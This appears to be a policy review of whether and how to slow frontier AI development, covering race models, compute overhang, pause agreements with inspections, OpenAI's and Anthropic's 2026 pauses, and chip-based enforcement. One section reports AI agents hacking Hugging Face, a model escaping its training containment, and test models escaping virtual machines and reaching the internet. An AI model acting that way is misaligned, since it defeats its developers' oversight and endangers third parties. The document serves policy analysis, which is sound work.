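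In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took risks in 33% of its choices when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When a prompt told it that it was running a company whose boss liked risk, the figures were 50% when last and 63% when leading. Such sensitivity to wording makes the models poor stand-ins for real companies. They may also fail to follow the game. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. These results should worry an AI company that lets a model make its competitive decisions, but they are weak evidence of how its human managers would respond to a law.

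### Why each developer moves too fast

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyses a race in which a disaster at one developer ruins all of them, which is closer to what people fear from frontier AI. Three developers each divide their compute among serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. The race starts when an AI model automates machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls this the takeoff period.

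In each month of this period, there is some chance, called the hazard, that developers lose control of their AI or that it fails catastrophically. Part of the hazard comes from using a capable model, and this risk adds up over time. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and this risk adds up as AI advances. Safety research reduces both, and in Gan's main scenario a year of it cuts the hazard of every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. Going slower therefore means more months of exposure, but developers know more about safety when they build the most dangerous models.

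The developers also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves the odds of winning it. A developer that arrives a year before two rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

Suppose the three developers are level and one considers arriving a month later. Gan uses V for the "value of a month", the amount by which total hazard over the takeoff period would fall if all three took a month longer. Each developer produces a third of the hazard, so a month's delay by one lowers the total by V/3. Its two rivals get the same reduction, but a self-interested developer ignores their gain and so counts only part of the danger it creates.

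The month's delay costs the developer 0.25% of its expected value because money that arrives later is worth less. It also lowers the developer's chance of winning the prize. In Gan's scenario the prize makes up half of the industry's value, and this loss comes to 2.5%. The developer therefore accepts the delay only if

V/3 ≥ 0.25% + 2.5%, or V ≥ 8.25%

Gan rounds this to 8.3%. For N developers, the condition is V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

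Under a common rule, all three arrive a month later together. The hazard falls by the whole of V, nobody's chance of the prize changes, and the only cost is the 0.25% from waiting. Developers who can rely on each other should accept any delay with V of at least 0.25%, a bar only one thirty-third as high. In Gan's main scenario, the early months of delay remove a lot of hazard and later ones remove less, so this difference in the bar becomes a large difference in speed:

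| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The full common rule nearly halts research. Research still finishes in under six years because Gan assumes that each developer's compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it is eventually enough for a lot of work. A less extreme policy, a 12-month delay, removes 28 of the 69 percentage points that the full rule removes.

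Gan chose the common rule to maximise the developers' own joint value, giving no weight to anyone else's survival. By Gan's formula, that value more than triples when the developers stop racing, because they are much more likely to survive to receive it. In this scenario, all three companies would be better off if a government forced them to stop racing, which none of them would do alone.

Developers probably race more because they are competing for the prize than because they ignore some of the danger they create, but the two causes reinforce each other. In the model, removing the prize for speed lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Keeping the prize but making each developer take into account all the danger it creates lowers the probability to 33%.

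### What Gan's numbers depend on

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half of their compute into capability research, and adjusted the effect of a head start until the model reproduced that share. The model's results are the 69 months and the 6%, which depend on another judgement from the same example, that a regime of strict safety checks would cut the 75% to about 40%.

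Some of the conclusions hold with different inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers it to 3.8%, and a racing developer's threshold for accepting a month of delay is about seven times the common rule's, instead of 33 times. Whether the race at full speed would take 9 months or 36, the best common rule lengthens it to between 63 and 84 months.

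The result reverses if people learn nothing about safety from a delay. Each extra month then only prolongs people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule shouldn't slow development. Opponents of a slowdown sometimes say that developers can learn to make powerful systems safe only by building them. Gan's case for delay would fail if that were wholly true. If it were only partly true, some delay could still be worthwhile, but it would be best to delay late, when there are stronger models to study. Gan's main scenario assumes that safety research is equally productive at every stage, so it can't be used to decide when to slow down.

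Gan also leaves out what customers lose by waiting. People die when a cure arrives four years late, and a discount rate of 3% a year doesn't capture that. By a rough calculation from Gan's figures, if each month of delay wiped out 2.75% of everything at stake, eleven times the rate Gan uses, the best common rule would put 3.1% of compute into capability research, with a 33% probability of catastrophe. That rule would be much looser, but the probability would still be less than half of what it is in the race.

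*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) does include the benefits of using the technology. It models many industries rather than a race. Each industry decides how quickly to adopt a technology while society learns how dangerous it is. The best path is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that don't bear all of the damage make the wrong choices. According to the published version, a rule that treats every industry alike helps but usually can't fully correct those choices. The paper's conclusion is therefore less drastic than Gan's, but in both models some delay is better when waiting brings knowledge.

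Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also makes developers feel safer and race harder, which cancels part of the benefit. When Gan raises every developer's share of compute for safety research from 5% to 25%, the share they put into capability research rises from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits speed. Safety requirements with no speed limit, such as those in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, can therefore reduce danger without slowing the race, and the extra racing doesn't make them counterproductive.

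### More developers and shared findings

More competitors make the race more dangerous in Gan's model. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Risk rises because each developer has one more rival to take the prize from and takes a smaller share of the danger into account. These figures are for an industry whose total hazard at any given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each additional developer adds its own hazard, developers may individually slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

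Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached a similar conclusion much earlier in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can improve their chances by skimping on safety. Adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can raise the danger, especially if success depends more on taking risks than on skill.

These results complicate the objection that rules entrench the largest firms. Losing a competitor may raise prices and concentrate political power, but in these models it also makes the remaining developers more careful. If the models are right, a rule that drives a fourth or fifth developer away from the frontier would make a race less dangerous, even if the rule had other faults.

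Openness could also remove the reason to race. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could win by moving faster. Each developer's research would also make everyone's models more capable, and Gan shows that a self-interested developer would then weigh the whole danger against what it would itself lose by waiting. All three would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone limiting their speed.

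In practice, companies release findings late and keep some of them secret, which restores the advantage of being first. Foreign rivals can also read the findings. In Gan's model, catastrophe means developers losing control, so the model leaves out the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with published work. A law that forced developers to publish everything might slow the race but still make the world more dangerous.

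### One developer's restraint and a common rule

A rule that binds only one developer works in these models like voluntary restraint by that developer. Gan compared it with the same restriction applied to all three:

| Limit on capability research | Rivals' share if only one developer is limited | Catastrophe, one developer limited | Catastrophe, all three limited | Share of the common rule's benefit achieved by one |
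|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% of compute | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If one of the three developers holds back, the danger falls by slightly less than a third, but that developer loses out to its rivals. Under Gan's formula, with the 0.06% limit, its chance of the prize falls from a third to about 1%, and its expected value drops by about a fifth even though everyone is safer. Each rival's expected value roughly doubles. A company that answers to investors therefore has little reason to volunteer, and if all three promised to go slowly, each would have a reason to break the promise.

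Rivals slow down in Gan's table, but this isn't guaranteed. With three developers, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would have without winning it, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main scenario the ratio is exactly three, so rivals don't respond to a very small restriction and slow down only in response to a larger one.

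The table also assumes that all three developers are equally dangerous. In the argument that regulation backfires, the restrained developer is the most careful one, so its absence matters more than its share of the compute suggests. If it produced only a tenth of the hazard, slowing it down would remove very little danger, and a reckless rival would almost certainly win the race. Restraint could then be counterproductive if the winner goes on to control the most powerful systems, but Gan's model doesn't cover what happens after the takeoff period.

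Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint without a government. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time in response to each other. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which rises steadily as knowledge improves. The firms race when the hazard is low and hold back out of self-interest alone when it is high. In between, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

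Firms gain from holding back only if the hazard is quite large. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 40% a year if they raced and 20% if they kept pace with safety. Keeping pace is better for the two firms together only if racing carries a hazard of at least 20% a year, or roughly an 18% chance of disaster each year. The firms count only their own lost profits, so they might race at a level of risk that everyone else would find unacceptable. But in the intermediate range of hazard, a rule might need little enforcement, because each firm would be content to go slowly once it expected its rival to do the same.

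Restraint of this kind requires each firm to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, the danger increases when teams know more about each other. The difference is probably due to timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond later, so information can't help them catch a cheat. Frontier developers can change course from month to month, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to rules on disclosure.

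A shared danger doesn't always give developers a reason to hold back. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) describes a model by Tan in which a disaster hurts the leader and the follower equally. Because the expected damage is the same either way, it doesn't affect a developer's choice between going first and going second. A developer may therefore race even when the race has a negative expected value. Kapelko proposes a voluntary coordinator that would arrange cooperation between developers, charge them for it and spend the fees on safety research. This would work only if the research didn't also make AI more capable. Otherwise each deal could speed up the race more than it improved safety, making the coordinator counterproductive.

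When racing is dangerous but profitable, a common rule generally does more in the race models than a rule for one developer, because it slows every dangerous project and removes the fear that a rival will take the prize. The models differ on whether developers could slow down voluntarily. A pledge collapses in Gan's model, where developers can't respond to each other during the race, but may hold in Fudenberg and Koh's, where they can, if the danger is great enough and nobody can cheat in secret. A government that wanted a dependable slowdown would still need a way to check compliance, and an agreement among the companies could raise antitrust problems.

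A rule for every American developer would fall between Gan's two cases, because it would restrain competition among the companies that use the most compute but not competition with China. The 12-month delay that cuts Gan's probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47% would use up the American lead of six to nine months, unless Chinese developers also slowed down, either under an agreement or because they had fewer new American models to learn from.

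## What a pause does when computing power keeps growing

A pause could do harm beyond a lost lead, because chips accumulate while developers wait. Opponents of a pause argue that progress would jump once training resumed, leaving safety researchers and governments less time to react to each new model. They often call the accumulated chips a "compute overhang".

The objection became prominent in 2023. That February, OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that building powerful AI sooner would probably make the last stage of AI progress slower, because there would be less of a compute overhang. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The AI researcher Nora Belrose replied to such proposals in September in the essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Belrose expected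 chips and algorithms to keep improving during a pause, and developers to use all the improvements at once when it ended. Belrose also thought a pause would slow safety research, because safety researchers learn mainly by testing ideas on capable models.

The objection is now stronger in one way, because AI models do a growing share of AI research. After a pause, the extra chips could run more copies of the agents that help design the next model, as well as a larger training run. If a pause covers only large training runs, researchers can also keep finding better methods in small experiments and apply them all later. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) prefers to restrict how developers use a new model inside the company, because delaying the training of the next one would create such an "algorithmic overhang".

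### How much compute builds up

If usable compute doubles every *d* months, a pause of *m* months multiplies it by 2^(m/d):

| Length of pause | Compute doubles every 9 months | Compute doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.04 times | 1.05 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 24 months | 6.3 times | 16 times |

The nine-month figure is Epoch AI's estimate for the chips sold each quarter. A developer restarting after a pause would use the installed stock, meaning all the working chips sold so far, which can grow at a different rate. If sales stayed at their current level, the stock would still nearly double in the first year. At present the two are growing at almost the same rate, sales by about 2.5-fold a year and the stock by about 2.6-fold.

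A single developer's computing power can grow faster than the world total. OpenAI's grew 17-fold over two years, doubling about every six months. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes growth of about 180% a year, or a doubling roughly every eight months.

Not all of this compute would be available for training. Customers use about half of OpenAI's compute, and if their number grew during a pause, serving them would take up some of the new chips. A long pause might also reduce chip orders, since companies buy many chips expecting better models.

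Extra compute doesn't speed up research in proportion, either. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that four times as much research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. The paper uses the same takeoff period as Gan's race model, which lasts 18 months at full speed. If compute doubles every six months, the pace that developers can manage at a given capability doubles every year. After a pause of *m* months at the start, the takeoff period then lasts *T* months, where

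2^(T/12) − 1 = (2^(18/12) − 1) / 2^(m/12)

A 12-month pause shortens the takeoff period that follows it from 18 months to 11.2. Developers therefore finish after 23.2 months, only 5.2 months later than they would without a pause. A two-year pause shortens the takeoff period to 6.5 months and delays them by 12.5 months.

The objection is therefore partly right. In this model, growing compute cancels more than half of the delay from a one-year pause, and developers pass through the most dangerous levels of capability faster than they would have without the pause. But they don't reach any level sooner, because they have the same number of chips on any date either way.

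### What developers do with the time

A pause is counterproductive if the faster progress afterwards adds more danger than the delay removes. In Gan's main scenario, two countries race, with one six months behind the other, and the probability of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers, the probability falls only to 71%, and the follower overtakes it. If the leader instead moves the compute it used for capability research into safety research, the probability falls to 29%. Compute grows at the same rate in both cases, so the difference comes from the safety research.

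These results assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes the takeoff period, for example because the winner can stop the other country's dangerous systems. If the follower's development stays dangerous until the follower also completes the period, the probability is 94% after the pause with safety research, compared with 99% for a full-speed race. A temporary pause by one country then achieves little, though it still doesn't increase the risk.

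Belrose's point about safety research is harder to dismiss, because a pause doesn't work if researchers have nothing useful to study. Dario Amodei partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough, and fail in enough interesting ways, to give researchers plenty to do. This answers Belrose's objection if the pause lasts a year or two, but after several years researchers might run out of things to learn from the same models.

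Governments could also limit the growth of compute directly. If the stock of chips stayed constant, no extra compute would build up during a pause, however long it lasted. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium, which restricts construction but not training, would let little compute build up unless companies kept buying chips and storing them in warehouses. That would be expensive because newer chips would soon make the stored ones obsolete.

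Another alternative to stopping research is to slow it, which avoids a sudden restart, although compute still grows relative to capability. A limit set as a percentage of a developer's compute allows more research every year as the developer adds chips, but a limit set as a fixed amount doesn't.

### Why a long agreement becomes harder to keep

Growing compute causes a different problem for a pause that two countries agree on together. Gan's paper is mainly about this problem.

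The follower in the model gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up even though it is only six months behind. If both countries stop, the gap stays the same. But the later in the pause the follower starts a secret programme, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up. It needs 12 months if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 if it starts a year later and 5.7 if it starts after two years. A longer pause therefore leaves the leader less time to discover a secret programme and restart its own.

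Let C be a country's payoff if both keep the pause, B its payoff if it breaks out secretly and gets away with it, and R its payoff if both race. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of *i* per month, and the other country has *w* months in which a response still helps. They discover it in time with probability 1 − e^(−iw), and the cheat then gets R instead of B. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

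i × w ≥ ln[(B − R) / (C − R)]

Inspections cost each country *k* × *i*, and neither will agree to pay more than it gains from the pause, so *k* × *i* can be at most C − R. The agreement can hold only if both conditions are met:

w ≥ k × ln[(B − R) / (C − R)] / (C − R)

In Gan's example C is 2.5, B is 3.2, R is 1 and *k* is 27, so the leader needs at least 6.89 months to respond. Inspections don't have to be very reliable. A 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to deter cheating, because a cheat that gets caught loses much more than a successful one gains. But as the time to respond shrinks, maintaining even that 32% costs more:

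| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough inspections | Most each country would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After 18.9 months, the time the follower needs to catch up falls below 6.89 months. From then on, the burden of inspections that would deter cheating exceeds the agreement's value to either country.

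Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, so the figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast, and it is very sensitive to those choices. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can hold until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it can't begin. A government that needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm can rely on the agreement only until month 10.9, and the date is the same if compute doubles every three months instead of six. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months and no agreement is possible at the original inspection cost. With the much higher risks in Gan's takeoff scenario, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating.

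Gan also assumes that being overtaken, even briefly, is a serious strategic loss. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still completes the takeoff period first. If only the final winner matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating.

The shrinking response time is still a problem because it results from growing compute, not from the payoffs Gan chose. A treaty could require faster detection each year, limit new chips or end the pause earlier. It could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research, which makes the pause more valuable to them and extends it to 25.5 months in the example.

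### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 7 August the company was slowing its upcoming Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason: in July, agents the company was testing had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

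Accounts differ on what OpenAI stopped in August. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes a two-week pause in testing models, while ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) describes a pause in some training. Some of OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold on 18 August, and the company didn't tell Reuters when the slowdown began.

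The second pause followed another failure. On 20 September a research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October (*Managing frontier AI risk*). It moved frontier training offline and used its strongest models to attack the new defences. These models found ways to escape from virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks meant to be isolated, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

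Both pauses gave OpenAI time for specific repairs, which is some evidence that a developer can use a short pause well. But they were too short to show whether growth in computing power during a pause leads to a jump in AI capabilities afterwards. Even if OpenAI's compute doubles every six months, it grows by only about 5% in two weeks.

### Amodei's proposals

The Hugging Face incident was one of two reasons Amodei gave in September for slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. His other reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which he said had sped up progress drastically since the summer. He proposed independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, limits on the pace of progress agreed among democracies and their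 companies, and an attempt to coordinate with China. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not ask developers to stop training.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them, and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

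- Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
- Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- Developers would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
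- Models could not pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety and security work. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to at least January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

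A waiting period stores up little compute, because the chips stay busy, but for the same reason it doesn't delay progress much. Researchers simply carry on with the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of applying the wait to every new model:

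| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay before superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent because both use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Even the proposed legal waiting period would therefore provide much less than Amodei's year or two. Most of that time would have to come from his other measures, especially the power to block models that aren't safe enough.

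Gan's results suggest that a national waiting period might even increase the danger. One rule in the model makes the leader do its research with AI systems that are several months old. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from the leader's own development from 75% to 68%, but raises the global probability from 80% to 87% if a foreign follower keeps racing. Such a rule would be counterproductive in the strict sense. It slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower nearly catches up and adds its own danger. Amodei wants to combine the waiting period with export controls and better security against theft, which would also slow the follower. In Gan's model, if the follower learns from the leader half as fast, it takes about three months longer to catch up with a leader that has halted.

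### Slowing down or stopping

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from a system it can't control. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. That total assumes no progress during the waits, so it is more generous than the 37 days Gould and Bostock calculated. Häggström compares Anthropic to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do.

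Amodei thinks a full stop would be neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that people would lose great benefits, and that developers can make AI safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that developers can't make AI safe.

If Anthropic stopped alone, its competitors would continue. In Gan's race model, even near-total restraint by one of three equal developers removes less than a third of the danger. Häggström would still want that modest benefit, and he hopes stopping would also alert the public. Amodei thinks Anthropic has more influence on other companies' safety practices if it stays near the front, though he admits this also speeds up AI development.

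Lifland proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If a year is enough, the United States might be able to pause alone for most of it, since in Gan's model a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Lifland expects the work to take many years, which would require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project's preferred plan includes a five-year joint pause, more than three times as long as the pause in Gan's example lasts. Such a pause would probably need limits on new chips or much cheaper inspections.

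## Enforcing rules through chips and data centres

A long pause would need dependable inspections, and so would a milder rule that some developers had reason to break. So far, the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on what companies report about their own training runs, and none has an independent technical way to check the figures, as Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). This weakness supports the objection that rules bind only the developers who mean to obey them. Supporters of compute governance, which regulates AI through the chips, data centres and cloud services it needs, think it could bind the others too.

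### Why chips are easier to control than code

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can regulate compute. Large clusters are detectable, because thousands of chips need a big building, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. It is quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and measure how fast they calculate. The supply chain is concentrated, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

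The other ingredients of AI are much harder to control than compute. Anyone who obtains a data set or an algorithm can copy it for almost nothing, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Thieves can copy a finished model in the same way. Skilled researchers are scarce, but regulators can't measure talent well, and telling people what they may work on soon conflicts with their civil liberties. Sastry and colleagues see a parallel between compute and uranium, which nuclear inspectors track.

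Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, but the same chips can simulate the climate, answer customers' questions or train a dangerous model, so a regulator who knows where all the chips are still has to find out what they are being used for.

### From lithography machine to data centre

Making an AI chip requires a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Export restrictions already stop it from selling them to China, and since October 2022 US rules have also covered other advanced chipmaking equipment and software. These controls are the earliest point at which a government can deny someone the means to make AI chips. They are probably also the hardest to evade, though some analysts think a factory could make high-end chips, much less efficiently, without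 extreme ultraviolet machines.

Nvidia designs most of the chips, and had over 90% of the market for data-centre AI chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, decides which chips are too powerful to sell freely abroad. Nvidia must investigate its buyers and refuse sales that the rules forbid.

Nvidia then sends its designs to a factory, usually one owned by TSMC in Taiwan. In 2020 TSMC did about 90% of the world's contract manufacturing of advanced chips, and Samsung did the rest. US export law applies to TSMC's products because it covers chips made with American technology anywhere in the world. Manufacturers know how many chips they have made and for whom, so it would make sense for a government that wanted a register of AI chips to start with them.

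Most developers rent chips from cloud companies, and outside China most of that business belongs to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained very large models. Owners of clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, also had to tell the government where the clusters were and how powerful they were. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that cloud companies can make such reports, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a customer tried to hide something.

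The owner of a data centre needs building permits and a grid connection, so local officials usually hear about a large site early. New York has paused permits, but mainly to protect residents from higher bills. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU impose duties on developers rather than data centre owners. Export controls are therefore the main way a government already blocks transactions in the supply chain because of what AI might do. They restrict who may buy a chip, but not what an American company does with one.

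### Finding the buildings

Researchers already find large data centres from satellite images and permits, and intelligence agencies can also use infrared images that show waste heat. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000. To find smaller sites, a government would need sales records, informants and the police.

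How useful this is depends on the rule. The table shows what sites of different sizes could do if their chips ran at half their peak 8-bit speed, an assumption Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. The power figures assume standard H100 servers and exclude cooling.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power for the servers | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match the estimate for GPT-6 Astra |
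|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 kilowatts | 2 years | about 1,900 years |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 3 hours | 3.6 months |

A data centre just small enough to escape notice would need about three years to repeat the largest training run in the public estimates, and by then the frontier would have moved on. Satellites and power records can therefore help a great deal in enforcing a rule about frontier models. They help much less in enforcing a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, because the same hidden site could exceed that limit in little more than a day.

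From outside a data centre, AI training can also look much like a climate simulation, because both draw a lot of power for a long time. Ansari found no published study of how often observers would confuse the two. The data centre's operator has better information. In one test, software that examined power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody was trying to disguise the work. Developers can also spread training over many small sites at extra cost. Rahman argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that this makes detection depend more on tracking chips and on informants.

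### Tracking chips and customers

A chip registry would give each advanced chip a number and record every sale and move until it was destroyed. Fewer than two dozen factories could make reasonably advanced chips in 2023, so registering new chips should be manageable. Finding the chips already in use would be harder. New chips will soon supply most of the world's computing power, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips are untracked, whatever their share of the total. Their argument holds for a fixed limit on training, which developers could break with old chips as well as new ones, but for a rule about the frontier, old chips matter less each year.

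Cloud companies could check customers' identities much as banks do. A company would find out who each customer was, who really owned its business and what the computing was for. It could also add up each customer's chip-hours and warn the government as the total approached a legal limit, without looking at any code or data. Billing systems already collect most of the figures this requires. But a cloud company can't see what its customers rent from competitors, so companies would have to share information. Customers could also still go to a country that didn't require checks.

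A location check works by timing a signal. Some of Nvidia's recent chips have a protected area that can hold a secret key. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs a reply with its key. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 750 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer without stealing the key. Brass and Aarne, whose work Ansari cites, estimate that a system with several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

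Congress is considering a bill that could require such checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters fit AI chips with a way to show whether anyone had diverted them. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among location signals, audits and other methods, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). In mid-November, Congress was negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defence legislation.

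The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately accepted that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Still, Foster's account fits Brass and Aarne's engineering estimate better than the trade group's does.

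### Inspectors and informants

Without any new technology, inspectors could visit data centres to count the chips, compare serial numbers with a registry and check that a closed hall was really switched off. International nuclear inspectors already monitor more than 700 facilities. But inspections are labour-intensive, and an operator can break the rules between visits. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the Chip Security Act mentions only "periodic" audits, so operators might have time to move the evidence. Random or short-notice visits would largely prevent this.

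Whistleblowers can help find a hidden cluster, because somebody has to buy the chips, install them and keep them running. A government could start protecting and rewarding informants fairly quickly. The results would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal they were, so such a programme should work better against a company with thousands of employees than against a small military project in a country that imprisons informants.

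### Controls that engineers still have to build

Ansari sorts 20 methods into four levels of readiness, with some methods at more than one level because they come in simple and advanced versions. These are some of the main ones:

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Works now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, trade data, on-site inspection, export controls, refusing service to a customer |
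| Needs more engineering | Cloud identity checks, location checks by software, chip registries |
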